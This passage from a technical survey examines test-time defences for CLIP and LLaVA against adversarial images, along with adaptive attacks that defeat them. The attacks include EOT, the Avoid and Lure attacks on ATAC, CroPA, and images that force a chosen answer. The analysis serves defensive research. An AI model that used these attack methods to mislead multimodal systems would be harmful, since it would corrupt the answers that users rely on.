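Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, leave the prompts alone and attack the incoming image a second time. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) uses PGD to find a small change that moves the image's vector as far as possible from its current position:

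$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{ttc}}}{\arg\max}\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

f is CLIP's image encoder and ε<sub>ttc</sub> is the defender's own budget, set to 4/255. The idea is that an attack has trapped the vector in a bad region, so almost anywhere else is better. Nothing in the formula points towards the right class. It also contains no list of classes, which makes TTC easier to place in front of a language model than TAPT's entropy loss.

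The same push would damage an unaltered picture, so TTC first tests whether the picture looks attacked. It adds random noise n and measures the relative movement of the vector:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Small amounts of noise move the vector of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". If τ, which measures this movement, is at least 0.2, TTC only adds the noise. Otherwise, it continues for a few PGD steps and averages the changes from each step, giving more weight to later ones.

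Across 16 datasets, TTC raised accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.8 points. Random noise of the same size raised accuracy under attack to only 3.9%, so the direction of TTC's perturbation matters. A vote over nine crops and mirror images reached 33.3%. At an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 20.6% with TTC and 7.8% with the vote.

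TTC weakens further against longer attacks. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, TTC reached 6.8% under PGD-100 at 4/255 on ten datasets, against 37.5% for R-TPT and 45.2% for the paper's own defence, MAC. MAC runs the counterattack on two views of the image and scales each counterattack by how far that view's vector moves under a further random alteration.

### Correcting the image vector

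Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, skip the pixels and change the image vector directly. ATAC makes five views of the picture, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It then computes how far each view's vector lies from the original's, averages these shifts, and checks whether they point the same way:

$$d_i = f(x_i) - f(x), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, \bar d)$$

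$$f^* = f(x) + \alpha\,\bar d \quad \text{if } c > 0.85, \qquad f^* = f(x) \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The paper prints d<sub>i</sub> with the opposite sign, which would move the vector away from the views and contradicts the paper's explanation of the method. Rotating an unaltered picture shifts its vector in scattered directions, so c stays low and ATAC does not change the vector. If the picture has been attacked, rotation partly undoes the attack, and the shifts then point in similar directions.

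Su and Balogh set α to 7, which moves the picture's vector seven times the distance to the average view, and then rescale the result to length one. Results barely changed for α of 3 or more. This suggests the corrected vector depends mainly on the direction of the shift and much less on where the picture's vector started.

The kind of view matters a great deal, and moving the pixels seems to be what breaks the attack. When Su and Balogh replaced the rotations and the mirror image with random changes of colour, robust accuracy on five datasets fell from 76.6% to 2.7%. MAC fell from 45.2% to 6.0% without its small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, but lost only 0.3 points without colour changes.

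### How an attack gives away the right answer

Under a PGD-10 attack at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. ATAC averaged only 60.2% on unaltered images, lower than on attacked ones. The gap between the two was widest on Country211, where the model must name the country in which a photograph was taken. ATAC was right on 16.5% of the unaltered photographs and 65.6% of the attacked ones.

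A defence cannot normally make a model better at recognising countries. Su and Balogh trace this improvement to the attack. PGD uses the true label to increase the loss for that label, which pushes the image vector away from the corresponding class. The direction of the push therefore contains information about the right answer. Reversing the push far enough moves the vector towards the true class, even for a photograph whose country CLIP could not originally identify.

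They tested this explanation on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on the true label. ATAC averages 58.1% accuracy on unaltered images from these datasets.

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moving the vector away from the original, without a label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
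| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 0.2% | 35.4% |

A very large attack budget strengthened the push and made ATAC more accurate. A targeted attack, which steers the model towards a chosen wrong label, cut ATAC's accuracy from 80.9% to 35.4% while fooling undefended CLIP almost as reliably as before. The lower figure is a better guide to multimodal models, since an attacker who wants a particular sentence from LLaVA also runs a targeted attack. It is still a substantial gain over no defence.

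*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same leak in two defences that average the vectors of noisy copies of an image, then move the original vector towards and past that mean. With strong settings, apparent robust accuracy peaked at 85.3% for a CLIP model that classified only 66.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the peak came under the strongest attack. The defences corrected up to about two-thirds of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified when those images were attacked, but almost none of them without an attack.

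The remedy is to attack only the images that CLIP initially classifies correctly and leave the others unaltered. With this change, no setting exceeded 66.5%. For DefendCLIP, one of the two defences, the leak had added 3.7 points at a budget of 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255 under the published settings. The leak is therefore a moderate error in some published results and a very large one in others.

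ReACT-CLIP adjusts the amount of noise for each image. It divides the distance that strong noise moves the image's vector by the distance that weak noise moves it, and uses more noise for the correction when this ratio is high. It leaves the vector alone if the ratio and the stability of CLIP's prediction suggest the image is clean. Across 12 datasets, it scored 58.5% under PGD-10 at 1/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, where TTC fell to 5.5%.

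A defence that is equally robust when the attacker's budget grows sixteenfold deserves some suspicion. The stricter protocol stops wrongly crediting the defence for images that CLIP misclassified, but on the remaining images PGD still pushes the vector away from the true class, leaving a direction that the defence can reverse. ReACT-CLIP's main results do not include a separate targeted attack like the one that revealed ATAC's weakness.

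### Running time

Defences that tune a prompt are much slower than those that change the image or its vector. Su and Balogh timed three defences on an RTX A6000 processor, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* has timings from an A100:

| Seconds per image | RTX A6000 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| ATAC | 0.02 | not tested |
| TTC | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| MAC | not tested | 0.14 |
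| R-TPT | 0.92 | 6.73 |

Sheng and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds for R-TPT on a third processor, so its absolute time is as uncertain as TAPT's, but the ranking is stable. Like TAPT, R-TPT must process each image separately, whereas TTC and MAC can work in batches. ATAC and ReACT-CLIP need no gradients. ATAC makes one pass through the encoder for each view, and ReACT-CLIP makes 14 passes per image.

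Reducing the number of views in R-TPT from 64 to 16 cut its time from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds and lowered its robust accuracy on a dataset of human actions from 41.0% to 40.0%.

### Attacks that include the defence

All of these defences rely on random or fixed alterations that disturb the attacker's pattern. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the image for many altered versions at once:

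$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\big]$$

A defence might randomly alter the picture, for example by cropping it, rotating it or adding noise. An attacker who knows the possible alterations can sample some of them at each step and follow the average gradient. The resulting pattern survives the alterations, but is usually weaker on the unaltered picture. Keeping the random numbers secret does not help the defender, because the attacker has prepared for the whole range of alterations.

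Some defences also contain a yes-or-no decision, such as ATAC's threshold, through which no useful gradient flows. An attacker can replace it with a smooth curve that rises steeply around the threshold. Su and Balogh did this in two attacks on ATAC, their own defence. The first, Avoid, fools plain CLIP while keeping the shifts scattered, so that ATAC does not apply its correction. The second, Lure, deliberately triggers the correction and chooses the pixels so that the corrected vector lands on a wrong class. They also tested TTC against a version of Lure from the paper by Xing and colleagues and a version of Avoid that they added themselves. All four attacks used a budget of 4/255 and only ten steps.

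| Average robust accuracy on six datasets | Ordinary PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

The individual results are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests samples of about 240 images per dataset, enough to establish drops of this size. Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining protection as "nontrivial" and add that attacks on it take longer, at 0.65 seconds per image compared with about 0.15 seconds or less for attacks on TTC. That extra time will not deter an attacker who needs only one image, and an attacker could also run more than ten steps.

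MAC kept more of its protection. An attack through its whole procedure, using EOT and 100 steps, cut its accuracy on ten datasets from 45.2% to 17.5%. Some parts of MAC have no usable gradient. The attacker ran these parts normally to compute the loss, but treated them as leaving their input unchanged when computing the gradient. This approximation is rough, so a more exact gradient might lower the accuracy further.

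Croce, Hein and colleagues reported similar results for older defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which presents case studies of nine defences for ordinary image classifiers. Once the attacks took the test-time step into account, none of the nine improved significantly on a model without it, and some made the underlying model weaker. The nine included Hedge Defence, which Xing and colleagues describe as the defence most closely related to TTC.

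Many of those older defences ran on adversarially trained models, which remained fairly robust when the extra step failed. Ordinary CLIP lacks this robustness, so TTC and ATAC dropped almost to zero. TAPT and TAME have an advantage because their starting prompts come from adversarial training. If an attacker made the tuning useless, TAPT might fall back to about the level of fixed APT prompts, which was 17.2% under AutoAttack at 1/255 with ViT-B/16, though the older case studies show that it could end up lower.

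An attack on TAPT, TAME or R-TPT would have to cover the views, the gradient step and the final answer, but the papers that introduce these defences do not report one. The closest is the attack in TAPT's supplement that also targets the alignment loss. The ATAC and MAC papers include R-TPT in their comparisons but do not design an attack against it. R-TPT scores 36.2% against the images built to defeat MAC, only slightly less than its 37.5% under PGD-100, but this mainly shows that an attack fitted to one defence may do little against another. R-TPT's vote over views looks like a natural target for EOT, since the attacker can average over the same kinds of views as the defender.

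### When the attacker does not know the defence

Researchers who propose these defences reply that real attackers rarely have this much information. Sheng and colleagues computed their attack images on CLIP before any tuning because they assume that an attacker relies on the public model and does not know what the victim adds to it. Xing and colleagues make the same assumption in their main tests, although they concede that an adaptive attack may get around TTC. Malik and colleagues describe the assumption most fully in the ReACT-CLIP paper. Their attacker has CLIP's weights, the class names and the wording of the descriptions, but does not know whether a defence exists.

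This assumption is reasonable for some attackers. Someone who posts altered images online to mislead whatever model reads them cannot tailor each image to an unknown defence. The assumption also suits a company that runs a defence privately and limits how often users can retry. In these cases, the results against ordinary PGD are relevant, as long as they do not depend on the leaked label.

The assumption that attackers don't know the defence is much less convincing when the defence is widely used. R-TPT, TTC, MAC and ReACT-CLIP all have public code with default settings, so an attacker can run a copy and test images against it. If a large provider adopted one of them, attackers would have good reason to find out which. Even without the details, an attacker who can query the model repeatedly learns which images fail and can adjust the next attempt.

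An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use to weaken it. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* tests defences against DI²-FGSM, a general-purpose attack that randomly resizes the picture in about half of its steps. The attack had the same budget and number of steps as PGD-100 and did not target any of the defences. Its random variation was enough to cut accuracy on the ten datasets to around half of what it was under PGD-100, from 37.5% to 20.8% for R-TPT and from 45.2% to 21.3% for MAC.

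## Moving prompt tuning from class labels to open answers

Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt tuning on a multimodal model that answers questions about attacked images. Four papers from 2026 develop related defences. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, present RITA, which compares a set of views of the image with several descriptions of each class. Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, weight each view by how reliable it looks. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* presents A-TPT, which alters the image least in the regions that matter for the classification. Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, tune a small correction to the image vectors instead of tuning the prompts. The main experiments in all four papers are on image classification with CLIP, and none includes question answering.

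*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, November 2026) compares its own defence with thirteen others on LLaVA-1.5 under attack, but it also omits TAPT and R-TPT from the tests, citing them only as related work. The closest experiment to a port of TAPT is in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025), which minimises an entropy over views of VQA images, but without any attack. The rest of the port has to be derived from TAPT's formulas.

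### Where the prompts would go

LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, so adapting TAPT to it would mean dropping the text prompts or moving them into the language model as extra vectors alongside those of the question. In classification, dropping them lowers accuracy only a little. When Wang and colleagues put prompts in the image encoder alone, TAPT averaged 48.9% under AutoAttack with ViT-B/16, compared with 53.8% for separate prompts in both encoders.

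The image prompts may work poorly with LLaVA. They were trained on ImageNet to move a single vector, which represents the whole image, towards the correct class description. LLaVA instead uses a vector for each patch, and its projection was trained on patch vectors from ordinary CLIP. Prompts that shift those vectors could make answers worse even on unaltered images. A provider could train new starting prompts on questions and answers, but every PGD step of that training would have to run through the language model.

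### Three substitutes for class entropy

The entropy loss needs a fixed list of K classes, which free text does not have. The nearest substitute is the entropy of each token. At position j, the model's probabilities for a token v, averaged over N views, and their entropy are

$$\bar p_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(v \mid x_i, q, y_{<j}), \qquad H_j = -\sum_{v} \bar p_j(v)\log \bar p_j(v)$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is a view, q is the question and y<sub><j</sub> contains the tokens written so far. These must be the same for all views, or the model would be averaging the third word of one sentence with the third word of another. Kaya and colleagues therefore pick each token from the averaged probabilities and add it to the answer for every view.

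Token entropy has a gradient and requires little computation beyond generating the answer, but it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. If all of a model's likely answers say that the man's shirt is yellow, but half begin with "Yellow" and half with "The", the entropy of the first token is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), the same as for a coin toss. The gradient step would only make one phrasing more likely. Asking for a one-word answer removes most of this problem.

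A second substitute is a list of K candidate answers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>K</sub>. The model computes the probability of writing each one and rescales these so that they add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p(a_k \mid x, q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(a_j \mid x, q)}$$

If the model scores a list of candidate answers, TAPT's loss applies unchanged and can be differentiated. This suits yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where each candidate is a single token and one pass through the model scores them all. For open questions, scoring the 3,000 frequent answers used by older VQA systems on 64 views would take 192,000 evaluations, and the list may still omit the right answer, such as the text on a sign in TextVQA. The model could propose its own candidates, but on an attacked image it might leave out the right one. RITA also relies on a list to store vectors from earlier images by predicted class, and these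 are of little use when every image comes with a new question.

The third substitute, semantic entropy, comes closest to what TAPT's loss measures. The model writes several answers at random, a second step groups those that mean the same, and the entropy is taken over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c), \qquad P(c) = \sum_{a \in c} p(a)$$

If nine of ten answers say in different words that the shirt is yellow and one says orange, the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten answers for each of 64 views make 640 answers, and some model has to judge which of them agree. No gradient flows through the sampling and grouping, but differentiating the formula gives an expression that samples can estimate:

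$$\nabla H_{\text{sem}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[\log P(c(a))\,\nabla \log p(a)\big]$$

Here c(a) is the group that contains answer a. A step that lowers this entropy makes answers from large groups more likely and answers from small groups less likely. The estimate is noisy with ten samples, and TAPT takes only one step.

| | What it measures | Cost | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Doubt about content and wording | Little beyond writing the answer | Yes |
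| Candidate list | Doubt among the listed answers | One pass for yes-or-no questions, otherwise up to one evaluation per candidate and view | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Doubt about content | Several answers per view, and a comparison of their meanings | Only a noisy estimate |

Test-time reinforcement learning already does something close to the third option. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers from a multimodal model on unlabelled test data and rewards those that recur, with a further term to control their diversity. In its object recognition example, accuracy rises as output entropy falls. *TTRSD* (2026) combines the same idea with multiple views. Both methods aim to improve accuracy on new tasks. Like TAPT's entropy loss, the reward could backfire on an attacked picture by strengthening a wrong answer, if most samples share it.

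Any of the three can be low for a wrong answer. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) reports that token entropy is markedly lower on average when a model is generating a response that reaches a correct answer, but that models can also be confidently wrong. A targeted attack makes a model confidently wrong by raising the probability of the attacker's sentence. As that probability approaches 1, the entropy of every token approaches zero. Kim and Um saw a related effect in CLIP when they tuned prompts to match a reference prediction on attacked images. The most confident view was the worst of the six references they tried, behind even a randomly chosen view.

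### Entropy tuning measured on VQA datasets

Kaya and colleagues tested SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small multimodal model, on 1,000 examples from each of nine datasets. They made 16 altered copies of each image and question and compared three ways of using them. The first averages the token probabilities over the copies. The second learns a weight for each copy at each token to minimise the entropy of the weighted average. The third fine-tunes the whole model on the answer that averaging produced, then restores the model's original parameters before the next question.

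| Score on unaltered images | Model alone | Plain average | Weights tuned by entropy | Model tuned on its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 73.2 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| AMBER (yes or no) | 68.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| GQA (general questions) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Mean of all nine | 43.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

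Minimising entropy did no better on average than plain averaging. The method tested is more limited than a port of TAPT would be, because weights can only select among the predictions that the copies already give, while a tuned prompt can change those predictions. Fine-tuning the whole model scored highest overall but made it worse at reading text.

Even the gain from averaging is less solid than the means suggest. The unaided model scored 0.0 on GQA and on OCRVQA, a dataset of questions about book covers. The same model gets 73% on TextVQA, so it probably failed on these two datasets because its answers had the wrong form. They account for nearly half of the average improvement. Altering only the questions gave a mean of 48.2, while altering only the images gave 43.5, slightly below the unaided model, and lowered the AMBER score by four points. Altering the images therefore didn't help when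 the pictures had not been attacked, though it could help repair the damage from an attack.

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) reached a similar result for CLIP on ImageNet-A, also without attacks. They varied one stage of TPT at a time. Selecting views raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points and the way of combining them by 2.1, while the gradient step changed it by −0.03. Selection by entropy also fell well short of the accuracy the views made possible. On images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one view was right, entropy ranked the right views above the wrong ones no better than chance.

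These results seem to conflict with TAPT, where the entropy step alone added 17 points on attacked images. Part of the explanation may be that TAPT takes its final answer from the whole image alone, so the crops can influence the answer only through tuning. R-TPT combines the predictions from its views, and tuning adds much less there. A port to LLaVA should therefore start with averaging over views, which needs no gradients, and add prompt tuning only if it brings a further gain under attack.

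### When a view changes the right answer

A mirrored cat is still a cat, so mirror images are harmless in most classification. Questions about position are different. Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the question is "Is the cup left of the plate?" A model that sees the scene correctly and is 95% sure on every view gives these probabilities:

| View | Yes | No | Entropy (nats) |
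|---|---|---|---|
| Not mirrored | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mirrored | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Average of equal numbers of both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model answers correctly for every view, yet the entropy of its averaged predictions is the maximum possible for two answers. TAPT's loss is the same as it would be for a model that guesses, and tuning penalises this model's correct answers.

The direction in which the penalty pushes the answer depends on how many of the views TAPT keeps happen to be mirrored. If mirrored and unmirrored views are equal in number, the gradient is zero. If TAPT keeps six views and four are unmirrored, the average probability of "yes" is 65%, and the step pushes all views towards "yes". The original picture keeps its right answer, but only because the prompts now make the model less sensitive to where the cup is. If four of the six are mirrored instead, the step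 pushes the original towards "no". When each view is equally likely to be mirrored or unmirrored, mirrored views are in the majority 34% of the time.

A narrow majority can do as much harm as a wide one. Sukumar and Thayasiyam show that, for each pair of classes, the sign of the entropy gradient depends only on which class leads in the average. They also point out that with Adam, the optimiser family that TAPT uses, the first step depends on the gradient's sign and very little on its size.

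R-TPT's loss would stay at 0.20 in this example because it drops the term that penalises disagreement, but its vote would still be close to a tie if the views included mirror images. SS-TPT scores each view by how stable its prediction is under weak alterations and how close its vector is to those of other views, so mirrored and unmirrored views of the cup could both score well. Kim and Um acknowledge a similar weakness, that several corrupted views may cluster together and earn high scores. Attack detection could also fail, because Malik and colleagues treat predictions that vary under weak spatial changes as a sign of attack, and mirroring would make an ordinary photograph of a cup look suspicious.

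Leaving out mirror images solves this case. Swapping "left" and "right" in the question would too, but only if the software can identify which words refer to positions in the picture. Crops cause harder problems. If a photograph shows five apples and a crop contains three, "three" is the right answer for the crop. The entropy filter may even be more likely to keep that crop, since three apples are easier to count than five, and tuning would then shift the answer for the whole picture towards three.

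Larger crops would leave out fewer apples. The standard procedure draws crops that cover 8% to 100% of the picture. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked crops by area as well as entropy, accuracy rose on 14 of 15 classification datasets. The likely drawback under attack is that a large crop differs less from the original and may preserve more of the attacker's pattern.

Text in images is easily damaged. A crop can turn "NO PARKING" into "PARKING", and mirroring makes most writing hard to read. Chen and colleagues tested other alterations on clean images. Compressing an image's frequencies, which removes fine detail, lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 71.1% to 54.9% on TextVQA, but only from 80.4% to 78.3% on VQAv2. Strong shrinking and smoothing also hurt LLaVA-1.5's text reading more than its captioning.

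A-TPT's idea of sparing important regions could help here, but which regions are important depends on the question. For the same street scene, one question may be about a sign and another about a coat. A version for open answers would have to compute the regions from the score of an answer token, whereas A-TPT uses the score of a class.

The most promising replacement for crops and mirror images is a sideways shift of a few pixels. Chen and colleagues shifted attacked images this way, wrapping the pixels that left one edge around to the other. A three-pixel shift considerably weakened attacks on LLaVA-1.5. A 14-pixel shift, exactly the width of a patch, helped much less because every pixel kept its position within a patch. The attacker's pattern evidently depends on that position. A three-pixel shift preserves left and right, the number of objects and nearly all text.

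A larger test applied one random shift, rotation or rescaling to each image before LLaVA-1.5 answered. The attacker used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and did not account for the defence.

| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.4% | 30.3% | 48.6% | 10.9% |
| One shift, rotation or change of scale | 76.0% | 66.7% | 46.8% | 40.4% |

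An attack that accounted for the full defence, which adds smoothing, partly bypassed its protection on TextVQA. Nobody seems to have used such shifts as the views for prompt tuning. Any tuning would also have to beat the gain from a single altered copy.

### Alignment carries over, but its reference may not

TAPT's alignment loss uses neither classes nor text, so a provider could compute it in LLaVA's encoder exactly as in CLIP's. The gradient would run only through the encoder, not the language model. In TAME's ablation, alignment without the entropy loss gave most of the protection. The filter that selects views relies on class entropy, so it would need replacing. Views could instead be selected by crop area or taken from a fixed set of small shifts, both of which are known before the encoder runs.

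The stored values are the weak point because they come from ImageNet's photographs of objects, whereas people also ask multimodal models about charts, invoices and screenshots. The vectors of an unaltered invoice probably lie far from the ImageNet averages, and the loss would pull them towards those of a photograph. TAPT cannot distinguish this distance from the distance that an attack creates. PromptAlign, an earlier method for unattacked images, has the same limitation. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), it also aligns image vectors with a stored proxy dataset.

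A provider could store separate reference means and variances for photographs, documents and charts, and choose among them for each image. But two pages with different words can have nearly the same mean and variance, so matching even well-chosen values does not ensure that the model reads the right words.

A defence that fits into a multimodal model does not necessarily protect it well. TTC, the counterattack on the image, also needs only the encoder. In tests by Chen and colleagues at 4/255, it raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images from 30.3% to 41.6% on VQAv2 and from 10.9% to 15.2% on TextVQA. AOM, another defence for CLIP, which works with noisy copies, reached 67.1% and 34.1%. Neither needs labels, so the difference must come from how well each one disrupts the attack.

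### What tuning would cost

LLaVA-1.5 turns each view into 576 image vectors, so the language model processes 36,864 vectors for 64 views. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each vector, which gives about 8.1 trillion operations per view for 7 billion parameters. The image encoder adds about 0.35 trillion per view. A backward pass through frozen weights takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass.

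The full procedure needs 64 forward passes to select the views, backward passes for the six that remain, and a final pass to answer the question. In total, this is 71 times the work of a single pass. The table excludes the question and the answer, which are usually short compared with 576 vectors.

| Estimated operations per question, in trillions | Total | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
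| No defence | 8.4 | 1 |
| Alignment loss alone, 25 views | 26 | 3 |
| Token entropy, 16 views, six kept | 194 | 23 |
| Token entropy, 64 views, six kept | 597 | 71 |

An Nvidia A100 running at half its peak speed would need about 0.05 seconds for the first row and 3.8 seconds for the last. Memory is also a constraint, because writing an answer from the average over 64 views requires storing the language model's intermediate results for all of them. These take up about 19 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the model's weights.

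The delay can be smaller than the operation count suggests, because a processor handles many views in parallel. Kaya and colleagues, also using an A100, measured 4.77 seconds per question with 16 views and 1.43 seconds without them, and memory use rose from 4.6 to 8.75 gigabytes. Their model is less than a third the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and these figures are for averaging, without a backward pass.

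The simplest way to reduce computing time is to use fewer altered views. With 15 views, SS-TPT averaged 46.8% robust accuracy over ten classification datasets at a budget of 1/255, compared with 40.4% for R-TPT with the same number. On Caltech101, SS-TPT with 15 views took 0.74 seconds per image, while R-TPT with 63 views took 1.67 seconds and was slightly less accurate.

T-VSS saves time in a way that works less well in LLaVA. It runs the encoder once for each view, stores the resulting vectors and learns one small shift that it adds to all of them. With 16 views it took 0.09 seconds per image on a dataset of human actions and reached 51.1% robust accuracy, while R-TPT with 64 views took 0.53 seconds for 50.9%. Computing the gradient takes little compute in CLIP, which predicts by comparing the image vector with the class descriptions, but in LLaVA the gradient has to pass through the whole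 language model. The shift would also have to apply to 576 patch vectors, and a given patch shows a different part of the scene in each crop.

T-VSS's results should be treated with some caution even for CLIP. With ResNet50, T-VSS correctly classified 20.3% of attacked aircraft images but only 18.0% of unaltered ones. This looks like the leak that Su and Balogh found in ATAC, where the attack reveals the true label.

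### Closed models and attackers who plan for tuning

Someone who uses GPT or Gemini through a chat window can still estimate semantic entropy by submitting several slightly shifted copies of a picture and comparing the meanings of the answers. Disagreement is a reason to distrust the answers, but agreement proves little because an attack may survive all the shifts. Each copy requires another query.

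A provider could run the whole procedure, but 23 or 71 times the computation for every image is hard to justify when nearly all images are harmless. Alignment alone, at about three times the computation, is more realistic. A provider could also reserve the steps that need the most computation for images flagged by a lighter test, but attackers would then try to avoid being flagged.

The computation needed would not stop an attacker who knows the defence and has a copy of the model. By the same arithmetic, 100 PGD steps through 64 views would take an A100 about 12 minutes per image, not counting the extra gradient through the tuning step. Kim and Um attacked the whole of SS-TPT on CLIP this way, with perturbations of up to 1/255. Robust accuracy fell from 81.0% to 69.3% on everyday objects and from 34.6% to 22.1% on textures. SS-TPT kept more of its protection than TTC or ATAC did against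 attacks designed for them, but the attacks on TTC and ATAC were allowed perturbations four times as large.

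## Attacks that question answering and reasoning make possible

Free text gives an attacker more to aim for than another label, such as a forced sentence, a missing object, a faulty argument or an answer that goes on and on. Most of the defences described so far try to move the image's vectors back to where they would lie if nobody had altered the picture. LLaVA's language model receives the picture only as these vectors, Z, so for any question q and answer a,

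$$p(a \mid x', q) = p(a \mid Z(x'), q)$$

If a defence turned Z(x′) back into Z(x), the vectors of the unaltered picture, every answer would return to normal, whatever the attacker's goal. Real defences restore the vectors only approximately. This approach also requires that an unaltered picture exists, and in some attacks on multimodal models there isn't one.

### One question or any question

The simplest attack fits the image to a single question, but an attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by tuning images to make a multimodal model answer "unknown", then asking other questions about the same images. An attack counted as a success only if the model wrote exactly the target text. The table shows the results for an open version of the model Flamingo, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

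| Attack success rate on new questions | Questions that suit any picture | Questions about this picture | Requests for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tuned on one question | 24% | 39% | 5% |
| Image tuned on ten questions | 67% | 86% | 31% |
| CroPA, ten questions | 92% | 98% | 34% |

CroPA, the cross-prompt attack, tunes an image to make the model produce a target text while shifting the question's vectors to prevent that output. The image is therefore tuned against questions that are harder to override than ordinary ones. Increasing the number of ordinary questions used for tuning did not achieve the same effect, because the gains levelled off at around ten questions.

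Rewording a question would defeat most single-question attacks but hardly any CroPA attacks. A user who asks a question in three ways and gets the same answer each time therefore learns little about whether the image is safe.

A CroPA perturbation still works mainly on the picture and model it was made for. Its success rate fell to nearly zero on other pictures and on models with a very different design. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related models, it was about 10%.

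Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced the main result and strengthened the attack by giving it a better starting point. They report that average success on BLIP-2 rose from 80% to 92%. Part of that comparison looks unreliable, because the baseline figures for two of the five target texts are identical to those listed for Flamingo elsewhere in the paper. For the other three texts, the average rose from 84% to 91%. Most of that gain came from captions, where success rose from 76% to 94%. Success on questions about the specific picture rose only from 91% to 92%.

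A second change, which also steers the encoder's internal vectors, made the images work better on other models. Images computed on BLIP-2 made LLaVA fail in 53% of cases, up from 30% with CroPA. But Mittal and colleagues counted any incorrect output as a success here, which is far easier to achieve than making the model produce an exact sentence. Images computed on Flamingo still made the other models fail in about 10% of cases.

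Restoring the image vectors would suit this kind of attack because the same altered vectors cause the wrong answer to every question. A single repair would correct all the answers, and the defence would not need to know the question. The main obstacle is the size of the attack's perturbation budget. TAME's robust accuracy on classification had already dropped to 18.3% at 4/255, a quarter of the budget CroPA used.

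### Forced answers and invented objects

An image that always produces "unknown" mostly just makes the model useless. Luo and colleagues point out that people could protect themselves this way, by treating their own photographs so that a model cannot extract personal details. Other target texts are more harmful, and the attack's success depends little on whether the text is a plausible reply. On Flamingo, "metaphor" succeeded in 87% of cases across all tasks, while "not sure", a much more natural answer, succeeded in 55%. The gap came mainly from captions and classification, since both texts succeeded at least 86% of the time on questions.

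A forced answer is fairly easy to notice, since a model that answers "metaphor" to questions about both the weather and a shirt is obviously malfunctioning, but it can be harder to remove. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) presents a way to generate images that force an answer, using a diffusion model, which creates pictures out of noise. Most attacks put their pattern into fine detail, which blurring removes. This one spreads the pattern over both coarse and fine detail, so simple smoothing is less likely to erase it. A defence that relies on blurring to restore the vectors would then fall short, even though there is still an original picture to restore.

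An invented object is harder to notice because the rest of the answer stays correct. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to attack another, and the attacker learns to add small patches of objects or texture instead of faint noise across the whole picture. If a patch looks like part of an object, the encoder is working correctly when it registers the patch. A defence would therefore have to detect that the patch does not belong in the scene, which is a different task from removing noise.

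### A driving model that misses one truck

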